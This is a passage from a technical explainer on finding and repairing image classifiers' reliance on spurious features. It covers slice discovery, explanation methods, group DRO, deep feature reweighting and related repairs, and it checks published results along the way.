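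Unusual images are often hard both because they show less of the relevant features and because other things in the image look different. When Salaudeen and colleagues searched wildlife photographs for a subset where better models did worse, they found partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, but not centred bobcats in daylight, which resembled the training photographs. A partly hidden animal shows less of its relevant features, while an infrared camera changes the look of the whole scene. A developer who suspects that infrared causes errors should compare the model's accuracy on clearly visible animals in infrared and daylight pictures.

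The second network lets us estimate how much of a loss is due to difficulty. If network A loses 12 points on grey-haired faces and a network trained on equal numbers of all four colours loses 5, difficulty probably accounts for about 5 points and reliance on hair colour for the other 7. The two networks should have the same design and a similar amount of training data, because a difference in either could also produce the gap.

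A stronger version of this control for conditional reliance is to train a second network on data with the opposite pairing, so that most black-haired people are women and most blond people are men. If hair colour is at fault, the failures should move to black-haired men and blond women. If black-haired women and blond men are simply harder to classify, both networks should do badly on them.

#### Checking the test itself

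A testing procedure can also have flaws that no single control reveals. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a planted feature to check for this. In the training set of 400 examples, feature A appears in every positive example and no negative one, while feature B appears in 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. A model trained on these data should either ignore B or treat it as a sign of the negative class. In the test set, however, B correlates with the positive label at about 0.6.

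A model that relies on A will now give positive answers mostly for examples that also contain B. A method that only measures correlations between features and answers would identify B as a cause of positive answers, although adding B to an example would have no effect or the opposite effect. A developer can run a small version of this experiment before testing real candidates. If the procedure identifies B as a cause of positive answers, it is detecting patterns in the test data rather than what the network uses.

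## Finding failures when the irrelevant features are unknown

A developer can test hair colour only after thinking of it. When nobody knows which irrelevant features matter, the developer can group the data automatically and look for groups where the network does badly. Such groups may suggest which feature is at fault, but people often misread them, so the developer still needs to test the suggested feature.

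### Clustering the data

Hu and colleagues propose a test that needs no feature labels. They tried it on their coloured digits as if nobody had recorded the colours:

1. They ran every image through a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet and kept the numbers that enter its final layer. These numbers are the image's embedding, and images that look alike usually have similar embeddings.
2. They split the images of each digit into eight clusters of similar embeddings.
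3. They joined the clusters across digits in order of size, apparently from largest to smallest. Subset D1 thus contains the largest cluster of every digit, and D8 the smallest.
4. They trained a network on one subset, then measured its accuracy on held-out images from that subset and its average accuracy on the other seven.

| Training subset | ResNet18, held-out | ResNet18, OOD | SqueezeNet, held-out | SqueezeNet, OOD |
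|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 96.06% | 94.37% | 96.62% | 95.59% |
| D2 | 94.56% | 87.22% | 96.30% | 93.91% |
| D3 | 97.75% | 43.19% | 96.77% | 43.17% |
| D4 | 96.59% | 37.79% | 96.42% | 42.40% |
| D5 | 95.39% | 41.65% | 95.39% | 50.99% |
| D6 | 94.67% | 56.17% | 94.67% | 59.14% |
| D7 | 91.84% | 43.60% | 94.56% | 61.75% |
| D8 | 79.07% | 34.86% | 86.05% | 43.14% |

Clustering produced damaging shifts. ResNet18 had its highest held-out accuracy on D3, yet it was right on fewer than half of the images in the other subsets. Hu and colleagues also use the table to favour SqueezeNet, the smaller of the two networks. Its OOD accuracy was higher in seven of the eight rows, and 6.4 points higher on average across all eight.

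However, the subsets shrink from D1 to D8, so the later rows reflect both the shift and a lack of training data. On D8, 79.07% and 86.05% correspond to 34 and 37 correct answers out of 43, the smallest test set that gives those figures. If D8 had 43 held-out images and they made up a fifth of it, the networks had only about 170 images to learn from. Their held-out accuracy was also low, which a shift cannot explain. Lack of data is a poor explanation for the D3 results, because held-out accuracy there was nearly 98%.

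To separate the two effects, the developer could train a second network for each cluster, using a random sample with as many images of each digit as the cluster has. Both networks would then be tested on the same images. Only the extra loss of the network trained on the cluster would be due to the shift.

Joining clusters by size is also a problem because the largest cluster of 3s need not resemble the largest cluster of 8s. If one is red and the other blue, colour predicts the digit within the subset, and testing on data outside it produces a conditional shift. If both are red, it produces a marginal shift. A subset can mix the two cases in unknown proportions. Some clusters may also group digits by slant or by how people write a 7, which changes the relevant features too. Hu and colleagues knew every digit's colour but did not report the colours in each subset.

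A developer could instead join clusters that look alike. Subtracting each digit's average embedding removes much of the information about the digit's identity, and the developer can then match the closest clusters. Training on one matched group and testing on another gives a mostly marginal shift. For a conditional shift, the developer could train on digits 0 to 4 from group A and 5 to 9 from group B, then test on the reverse.

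Even with these changes, the test evaluates new networks trained on parts of the data and does not identify the feature behind a drop in accuracy. A developer with a finished network needs a method that starts from that network's own errors.

### Searching a finished network's errors

Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices, which are groups of examples that share something and on which a trained model does unusually badly. *LADDER* (2024) defines an error slice within a class Y as a subset that lacks some attribute and has an error rate far above that of the whole class. Patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube are an example. OODSelect, described earlier, also works without feature labels, but it needs a large collection of models.

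Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced an influential method with three steps: embed, slice and describe.

Domino embeds the images with CLIP or a similar model. CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions, maps both into one space, so that a photograph of a snowy road lies near the words "snowy road".

To find slices, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Let zᵢ be an image's embedding, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the network's prediction. Domino looks for groups S₁, S₂ and so on that maximise

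Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ.

The factor for zᵢ favours groups of similar images, and the factors for yᵢ and ŷᵢ favour groups with the same kind of error. A larger γ gives the errors more weight relative to the similarity. For a bird detector that relies on blue skies, one group might contain images of blue skies that the network mislabels as birds.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for its most common class. It then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the closest match for a slice of bird photographs would often be "bird".

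#### How often Domino finds a known failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each case had a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model was known to do badly. They made some slices rare in training, gave others noisy labels, and created others by correlating the label with another attribute. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the photographs, the first phrase it returned to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 34.7% of cases with rare slices and 41.0% of cases with correlations.

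Domino missed most of the known failures in these tests. A miss is hard to interpret when the model is a real network, because Domino may have found a different genuine weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated models whose errors outside the known failures were random.

On the correlation slices, the much simpler method of sorting images by their correct label and the network's prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. This is probably because a network that relies heavily on skies makes most of its false detections on skies without birds and mostly misses birds without skies. Sorting the errors by type then recovers both groups. A developer who suspects conditional reliance should look through the sorted errors before trying anything more elaborate.

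Confident errors deserve attention first. The confusion score from *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* can help find them. For each image, it averages several networks' probabilities for each class j to get pⱼ, calculates −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, and averages the result over training. The sum is about 0.2 if the averaged probabilities are 95% for one class and 5% for another, and 2.3 if they are equal across ten classes. Errors with low scores include aeroplanes over the sea, which networks confidently classify as ships. They also include mislabelled images, so the developer should check the labels before looking for a feature at fault.

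#### The choice of embedding

The embedding limits which slices a method can find. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings with the activations of the network under test. They measured precision as the share of a slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the true slice. For photographs and trained networks, precision was nearly 15 points higher with CLIP.

The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A network that relies on a feature must represent it, so its activations are a reasonable place to look for that feature. They are less useful for finding a feature that makes the task harder but that the network ignores. An outside embedding can represent such features, but it may miss a faint scanner mark that the network has learned to use.

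### Naming failures with language models

Methods that cluster images first and then describe the clusters often produce slices that people can't make sense of. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes this to embeddings that mix several properties, and describes a move towards tagging images first and then searching for tag combinations on which the model makes many errors. But tags such as "bicycle", "person" and "night" don't record whether the person is in front of the bicycle or beside it, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tags.

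Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, have a language model write complete descriptions of possible failures, which they then check against the errors. Their method is for object detectors, which must find each object in an image and mark its position:

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground".
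2. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, describes regions in a sample of the images. The language model looks for recurring properties in these descriptions, such as a person or a car blocking the view, and turns them into further hypotheses.
3. For each hypothesis and region, the vision-language model answers whether the region fits. Its preference for "yes" over "no" becomes a score between 0 and 1.
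4. A statistical check keeps the hypotheses for which errors become more common as the score rises.

The score in the third step is e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)), where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw outputs for the two answers. In the fourth step, Zhang, Wang and colleagues discard regions with scores of 0.5 or less and sort the rest. They then fit a straight line to the errors in each of a series of overlapping windows and keep the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

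That threshold looks too easy to pass when a window is small. If a window contains five regions with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector is wrong only on the last two, the slope is 30, although five regions are very weak evidence of a trend. The researchers also tried a stricter check that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error and a p-value below 0.05. The stricter check is better for a developer with only a few matching regions.

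To evaluate the method, they collected over 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three experienced researchers examined the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, and defined 42 kinds of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. For the detectors, the precision of the ten top-ranked examples was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The researchers had updated two of the earlier methods with GPT-5.2, so the advantage over those two did not come from using a newer language model.

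Errors in this benchmark are tidier than real ones because the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 defined slices. This makes scoring easier but removes the scattered errors that a developer would have to sort through. The precision of 0.73 describes the examples within the slices, not the share of named failures that are real.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues against using any outside model, because such models have no connection to how the analysed network reaches its decisions. A vision-language model may describe a slice as "snow" when the network is responding to brightness. *CB-SLICE* instead analyses concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-defined concepts and then use them to predict the label. It looks for slices among those concepts, so the slice names are tied to the network's decisions, but ordinary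 networks have no such concept layer.

An alternative is to experiment on the network directly. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that proposes an attribute, tests whether the network relies on it, and starts again if the conclusion does not fit the network's behaviour. In tests on 130 models built to depend on particular attributes, the agent performed considerably better when it could revise its conclusions. It also identified attributes that influence CLIP's image encoder and the object detector YOLOv8.

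### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Most slice discovery methods leave the final step to a person, who looks at the images in a slice and decides what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and recruited 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning.

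The students saw slices from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and from a baseline that picked errors at random. Each slice had 20 photographs of one object, such as a giraffe or a train, with the network's errors marked. Students described a group they thought the network did badly on and selected the photographs that fitted. Three students saw each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses.

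To check the hypotheses, Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to find photographs that seemed to match each description, and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They compared the network's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object, and counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching photographs. They could check only the 136 hypotheses that had 15 or more matching photographs.

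| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Average photographs that fit, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, while PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant. Some of the verdicts are uncertain, because with only 15 photographs the standard error of an accuracy can be as large as 13 points. Domino's 73% is compatible with its 36% in the earlier tests, because the 73% is the share of people's conclusions that are right when they use it, and the 36% is the share of known failures that it finds.

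The students could not tell whether a hypothesis was correct from how many of the slice's photographs it fitted. The correlation between that number and the size of the network's accuracy gap was only 0.08 (p = 0.47). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods select errors. Suppose a network recognises 80% of giraffes, whether or not there are trees nearby. If the dataset has 500 photographs of giraffes near trees, the network misses 100 of them. A method that shows 20 of those misses presents a coherent group with an accuracy of zero, even though trees don't affect the network's accuracy.

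The three students also disagreed about what they saw. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person instead confirms whether individual examples belong to a slice, and the algorithm uses each answer to refine the slice and choose what to ask next. The researchers tested this on toxic-text classifiers. The method could make a slice's boundaries clearer, but someone must still recognise the slice and check that the model does worse on it.

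### Explanation methods as bug finders

Developers also look for unknown features with explanation methods, which try to show what a trained network bases its answers on. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Concept activation measures the network's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

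Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three by planting features. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They classified a network as spurious if adding the planted feature changed over 85% of its answers from other classes to the associated class, and as normal if it changed less than 10%.

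#### Heat maps that give false alarms

They compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the planted feature, scoring visual similarity so that identical images get 1. On hand X-rays with the tag, the simplest method scored 0.65 for spurious networks, but also 0.56 for normal networks, which ignored the tag. For the dogs, normal networks scored higher than spurious ones, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A map that highlights a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

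A developer who doesn't know about the tag may not have images that include it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on X-rays without the tag and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. For the simplest method, the similarity was only 0.37, which is weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But a developer without a normal network for comparison would not know which differences matter.

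#### The blinded study

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew that the network might rely on a spurious feature. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, warned |
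|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that had both a warning and concept activation gave the spurious network a median rating that amounted to rejection. Among people who had no warning, those with heat maps or concept activation rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. A one-point difference might prompt a closer look, but it would not stop a release.

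#### What a trained classifier can read from the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the person with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious network. For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

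On the 3dshapes dataset, the classifier was right for 98.7% to 100% of the heat maps, depending on the feature. It was almost as accurate on images that neither contained the planted feature nor belonged to the class associated with it, where people could see nothing suspicious. On the other dataset, dSprites, its accuracy with heat maps was 72% to 83%.

The classifier does not yet give developers a way to find unknown features, because it was trained on dozens of networks with the same planted feature that it later had to detect. Anyone able to make those networks already knows the feature. A more useful experiment would train the classifier on networks with planted squares and stripes, then test it on networks with features that were absent from its training.

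*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports another failure of heat maps. Its method alters features with an image generator and tests how the network responds. This showed that two networks with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features, one on broad, low-level cues and the other on finer details. SpRAy, an older method that clusters heat maps, did not reliably find these patterns, especially when the irrelevant feature usually appeared with the class.

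#### Features inside the network

Researchers use newer interpretability methods to look for concepts in a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, converts a list of activations into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, then reconstructs the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a recognisable concept. They can strengthen or suppress an entry and see how the output changes.

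Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that these methods are not yet dependable enough for debugging. Changing one entry often affects several behaviours, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several entries may seem to control the same behaviour. They cite a study in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

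They also give an example in which every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" then looks the same as one that responds to "man", and no amount of held-out data with the same pattern can separate the two. Even a developer who looks inside the network needs examples that break the pattern, such as sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

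In one of the successes the paper describes, experts corrected the intermediate concepts that a network had predicted from knee X-rays, and the network's assessments of arthritis improved. But the experts had chosen those concepts beforehand, so the method could not have revealed a feature that nobody had considered.

### From a discovered set to a tested feature

A slice or a heat map is best treated as a suggestion. Suppose an image classifier often misses broccoli, and a slice shows 20 missed examples on pizzas. In Johnson and colleagues' study, all three students who saw one of the slices settled on the description "broccoli on pizza". To find out whether such a description is right, the developer can proceed as follows:

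1. Ask two or three people to describe the slice separately, and keep every description that differs. One person might write "on pizza" and another "cut into small pieces".
2. Make each description precise enough for somebody else to sort photographs by it.
3. Collect fresh photographs that fit the description, along with others of broccoli that do not. The people who sort them must not see the network's answers, and the original 20 photographs must stay out.
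4. Measure accuracy on both groups.
5. If there is a gap, vary the competing features separately, with new photographs or by editing existing ones.

The third step guards against the error in the giraffe example, because the new group will contain successes as well as failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve examples that contradict a hypothesis, since people tend to look for examples that confirm it. For the pizza hypothesis, these would be photographs of broccoli on pizza that the network recognises.

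As with hair colour, small groups can confirm only a large effect. If accuracy is 60% on 40 photographs with pizza and 85% on 100 without it, the 25-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points.

The fifth step distinguishes pizza from small pieces, which usually occur together:

| New photographs | If pizza causes the errors | If small pieces cause the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Large florets on a pizza | Low accuracy | Normal accuracy |
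| Small pieces on a plate | Normal accuracy | Low accuracy |

Low accuracy in both rows would suggest that each feature contributes to the failure, while normal accuracy in both would suggest that the network fails only when the features occur together. The developer can also edit out the pizza and leave the broccoli unchanged, using the controls for editing traces described for hair colour.

If pizza causes the errors, the developer has found a bug in Hu and colleagues' sense and can measure it with marginal and conditional shifts. If small pieces cause them, the photographs may show too little of the vegetable's shape, and changing the backgrounds in the training data would not help.

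## Repairing the model and testing it again

The right repair for a bug depends on whether the irrelevant feature predicted the label in the training data. If it didn't, the training data probably included too few of the feature's values, and the developer can add examples with the missing values. If it did, more data with the same pattern would only reinforce the bug, so the developer has to remove the correlation between the feature and the label.

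### Adding the missing values

Network A in the invented hair-colour example was trained on photographs in which nobody had grey hair, and it lost 12 points on grey-haired people. The most direct repair is to collect photographs of grey-haired people and retrain. A handful may not be enough. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with tinted photographs of cats and dogs, about 20 greenish photographs were too few.

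The new photographs should also contain men and women in equal numbers. If most of the grey-haired people are men, grey hair will predict "man", and the developer will have replaced a marginal problem with a conditional one.

Data augmentation takes less work than collecting new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as "feature removal", because a network that trains on many altered versions of an image learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. For the coloured digits, a program could give each digit a new random colour every time the network sees it. The alterations must leave the relevant feature intact. Random rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, and random hair colours would remove the feature a network needs to recognise blond hair.

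### Breaking the link with the label

Researchers usually use the Waterbirds dataset to test repairs for conditional reliance. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in 2019, pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images.

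#### Balancing the groups

The simplest repair is to make the four groups equally common. The developer can keep 56 images from each group, which discards 95% of the data, or keep all the images and draw from the four groups equally often during training. Either way, half of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background's term in the log-odds formula becomes zero.

If training samples are drawn equally often from each group, the network trains on each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. It may then memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise waterbirds in general.

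#### Weighting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss of the worst group, not of all the examples together:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm changes the emphasis gradually:

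1. Calculate the current loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η L_g), where η is a small number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the network using the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and one group's loss stays 1.4 above that of the others. Over ten steps, that group's share of the weight rises from 25% to 57%.

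Group DRO can also fail when the network memorises the training images. Once it fits every image, the loss is close to zero for every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that Sagawa and colleagues counter this with a strong penalty on large network weights and by stopping training early. Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images, where C is a setting the developer chooses. For Waterbirds, this adds about eight times as much to the smallest group's loss as to the largest group's.

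#### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinary network has already learned to extract the relevant feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. The developer retrains only that layer, keeping the rest frozen, on a small set of images with groups of equal size. This takes little computing, but the network should not have trained on these images before.

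Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, show why this repair is often incomplete. They joined pictures of objects to pictures of digits, using the object as the label and the digit as the irrelevant feature. For each image, they replaced the object and measured the change in the network's output, then did the same for the digit. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total of the two changes after ordinary training and 81.6% after DFR. The figure was 95.6% for a network trained on data in which the objects and digits were uncorrelated.

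The digit kept its influence because the network, like many image networks, averages each internal feature over the whole picture just before the last layer. The object and digit occupy different places, but averaging mixes them into the same numbers. The last layer can't discard these mixed numbers without losing some information about the object. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a trainable weighting of locations, which raised the object's share to 95.2%.

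### How well the repairs work with little data

Published results often come from datasets with hundreds of minority examples, in which the usual correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label doesn't hold. Delzer and Bender wanted harder conditions, closer to those in medicine. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the irrelevant feature matched the label in 98% of the images. Each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, has 1,507 images and a weaker, natural correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth.

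Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, then applied several repairs to the same network. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) often worked best. It edits an image just enough to change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered something irrelevant to the label, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

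The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images. Delzer and Bender supplied the correct group labels to DFR and group DRO.

| Task | Irrelevant feature | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
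| Tumour in tissue | Hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Growth stage of a follicle | Size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Even after the best repair, the network was wrong on almost half of the worst group in three of the five tasks. Differences of a few points on the follicle task mean little, because its test set has only about 150 images.

The comparison puts DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so the loss was near zero and the layer hardly changed. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still made mistakes. CFKD had the advantage of a teacher, a second network trained on balanced data. A human expert could be the teacher instead, but would have to judge thousands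 of edited images.

### Repairs without group labels

Balancing, group DRO and DFR all require labels for the irrelevant feature on at least some images. Several methods try to find the minority examples automatically. Just Train Twice (JTT), for instance, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The first network's training has to stop before it memorises the minority examples, and developers usually choose the stopping point with group-labelled validation data.

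Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a signal that is available after training has finished:

1. Train a network until it fits the training data.
2. Blur every training image by a fixed amount and record whether the network's answer changes.
3. Divide each class into images whose answer changed and images whose answer did not.
4. Train again from the original starting point, drawing equally often from each of the resulting groups.

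Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as the background, and memorises the exceptions individually. Memorised answers should change more easily when the image is altered. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the answer for about 70% of the images in both minority groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

| Test group | Ordinary training | Rebalanced by blurring | Rebalanced by true groups |
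|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, and true group labels raised it to 85.8%. The gain for landbirds on water was smaller, at 3.2 points compared with 11.9.

Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group. Kumar considers it mostly harmless to give extra weight to the other 293, which came from majority groups. But doing so makes the repair less effective. We can calculate from the published group sizes and flagging rates that about 18% of landbirds in the rebalanced training data were on water and 26% of waterbirds were on land. Both shares were originally 5%, and rebalancing with the true group labels would have raised them to 50%, so the method weakened the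 correlation between bird and background without removing it.

The blur may also suit Waterbirds particularly well. It destroys fine detail but preserves broad areas of colour, so it could hide the bird and leave the background. If that is why the answers changed, the method might fail when the irrelevant feature is a small detail, such as the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. Kumar tested one dataset, one amount of blur and one training run, and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions.

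Comparing its gain with those in other papers would be misleading because the baseline scores differ. Ordinary training scored 57.3% in Kumar's experiment but 69.1% (with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs) in Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues' *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026).

### Choosing among repaired models

Every repair has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the length of training. Ordinary held-out accuracy is a poor way to choose them because a successful repair usually lowers it. If we weight Kumar's group accuracies by the mix of groups in the training data, ordinary training scores 97.0%, rebalancing by blurring 96.0% and rebalancing by true groups 95.3%, so a developer choosing by this score would reject both repairs.

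#### The DomainBed result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed suite to compare methods for domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and must work on a new one. In 2020 they reported that ordinary training was about as good as eight specialised methods when everyone used the same networks, the same augmentation and equal effort in choosing settings. They trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets and chose the settings in three ways:

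- by accuracy on validation data from the training domains;
- by leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it;
- by accuracy on validation data from the test domain, which they call an oracle because a developer would not normally have such data.

The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets, then results for Colored MNIST alone. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features that support the same final classifier in every domain.

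| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training, average | Best specialised method, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One domain left out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. This was an important correction because researchers had often compared carefully tuned new methods with weak baselines.

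However, the benchmarks may not have tested whether methods can reduce reliance on spurious features. Some of DomainBed's datasets show accuracy on the line, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that such datasets cannot expose this reliance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain affects how images map to labels. A tie on the other six is therefore weak evidence about repairs for conditional reliance.

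On Colored MNIST, IRM was 11.7 points better than ordinary training when settings were chosen by oracle selection, but no better when they were chosen using validation data from the training domains. The search had included good settings for IRM, but others scored higher on the validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

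#### Two validation images per group

Accuracy averaged over groups is a better criterion than overall accuracy, provided that each group has enough validation images. Before any repair, Delzer and Bender's tumour network scored 99.0% on its validation set but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size. Averaging the validation accuracy over the four groups gave 75.0%, still about 20 points above the test accuracy. The published figures imply that each minority group had only two validation images, and that the network classified both correctly in one group and both incorrectly in the other. On the test set, its accuracy in the worst group was 9.2%.

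With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one setting gives a true accuracy of 60% on a minority group and another gives 40%. The worse setting will score higher on the two images 18% of the time, and the two will tie 35% of the time. Searching over many settings makes a misleadingly high score more likely. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 50% on both minority groups, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them gets all four images right, assuming independent errors.

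Delzer and Bender suspect that such luck affected their own results. They repeated the repairs with group labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps. For one minority group in the smiling task, only 20% of these labels were correct. Yet group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with the SpRAy labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones. Poor labels should not help, so the most likely explanation is that two validation images per group were too few to pick a good version of the network. Delzer and Bender do not compare the chosen settings with the best available ones, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost this way.

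#### Hidden help from validation labels

Some methods train without group labels but still use them for validation. Gourabathina and colleagues compared many repairs with and without group labels for validation. Their own method, MARLA, takes the examples for which the network gives the correct label a low probability, finds the directions along which their features vary most, and corrects the outputs only along those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

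| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT, no group labels | JTT, group labels for validation | MARLA, no group labels | MARLA, group labels for validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 67.2% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Without group labels, JTT lost most of its benefit on Waterbirds and was worse than no repair on the other two datasets. For Waterbirds and CelebA, its higher figures come from the original JTT paper and the lower ones from runs by Gourabathina and colleagues, so differences other than the missing labels may contribute to the drop. Both GRACE figures come from their runs.

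Repairing a model with labels for only some groups can leave it worse on the others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission from group DRO has one of two undesirable results. Either ordinary training already does as well on the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted one. The theorem does not identify the group or show how often the harm occurs, but it is a reason to test groups that were not used in the repair.

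### When removing one shortcut exposes another

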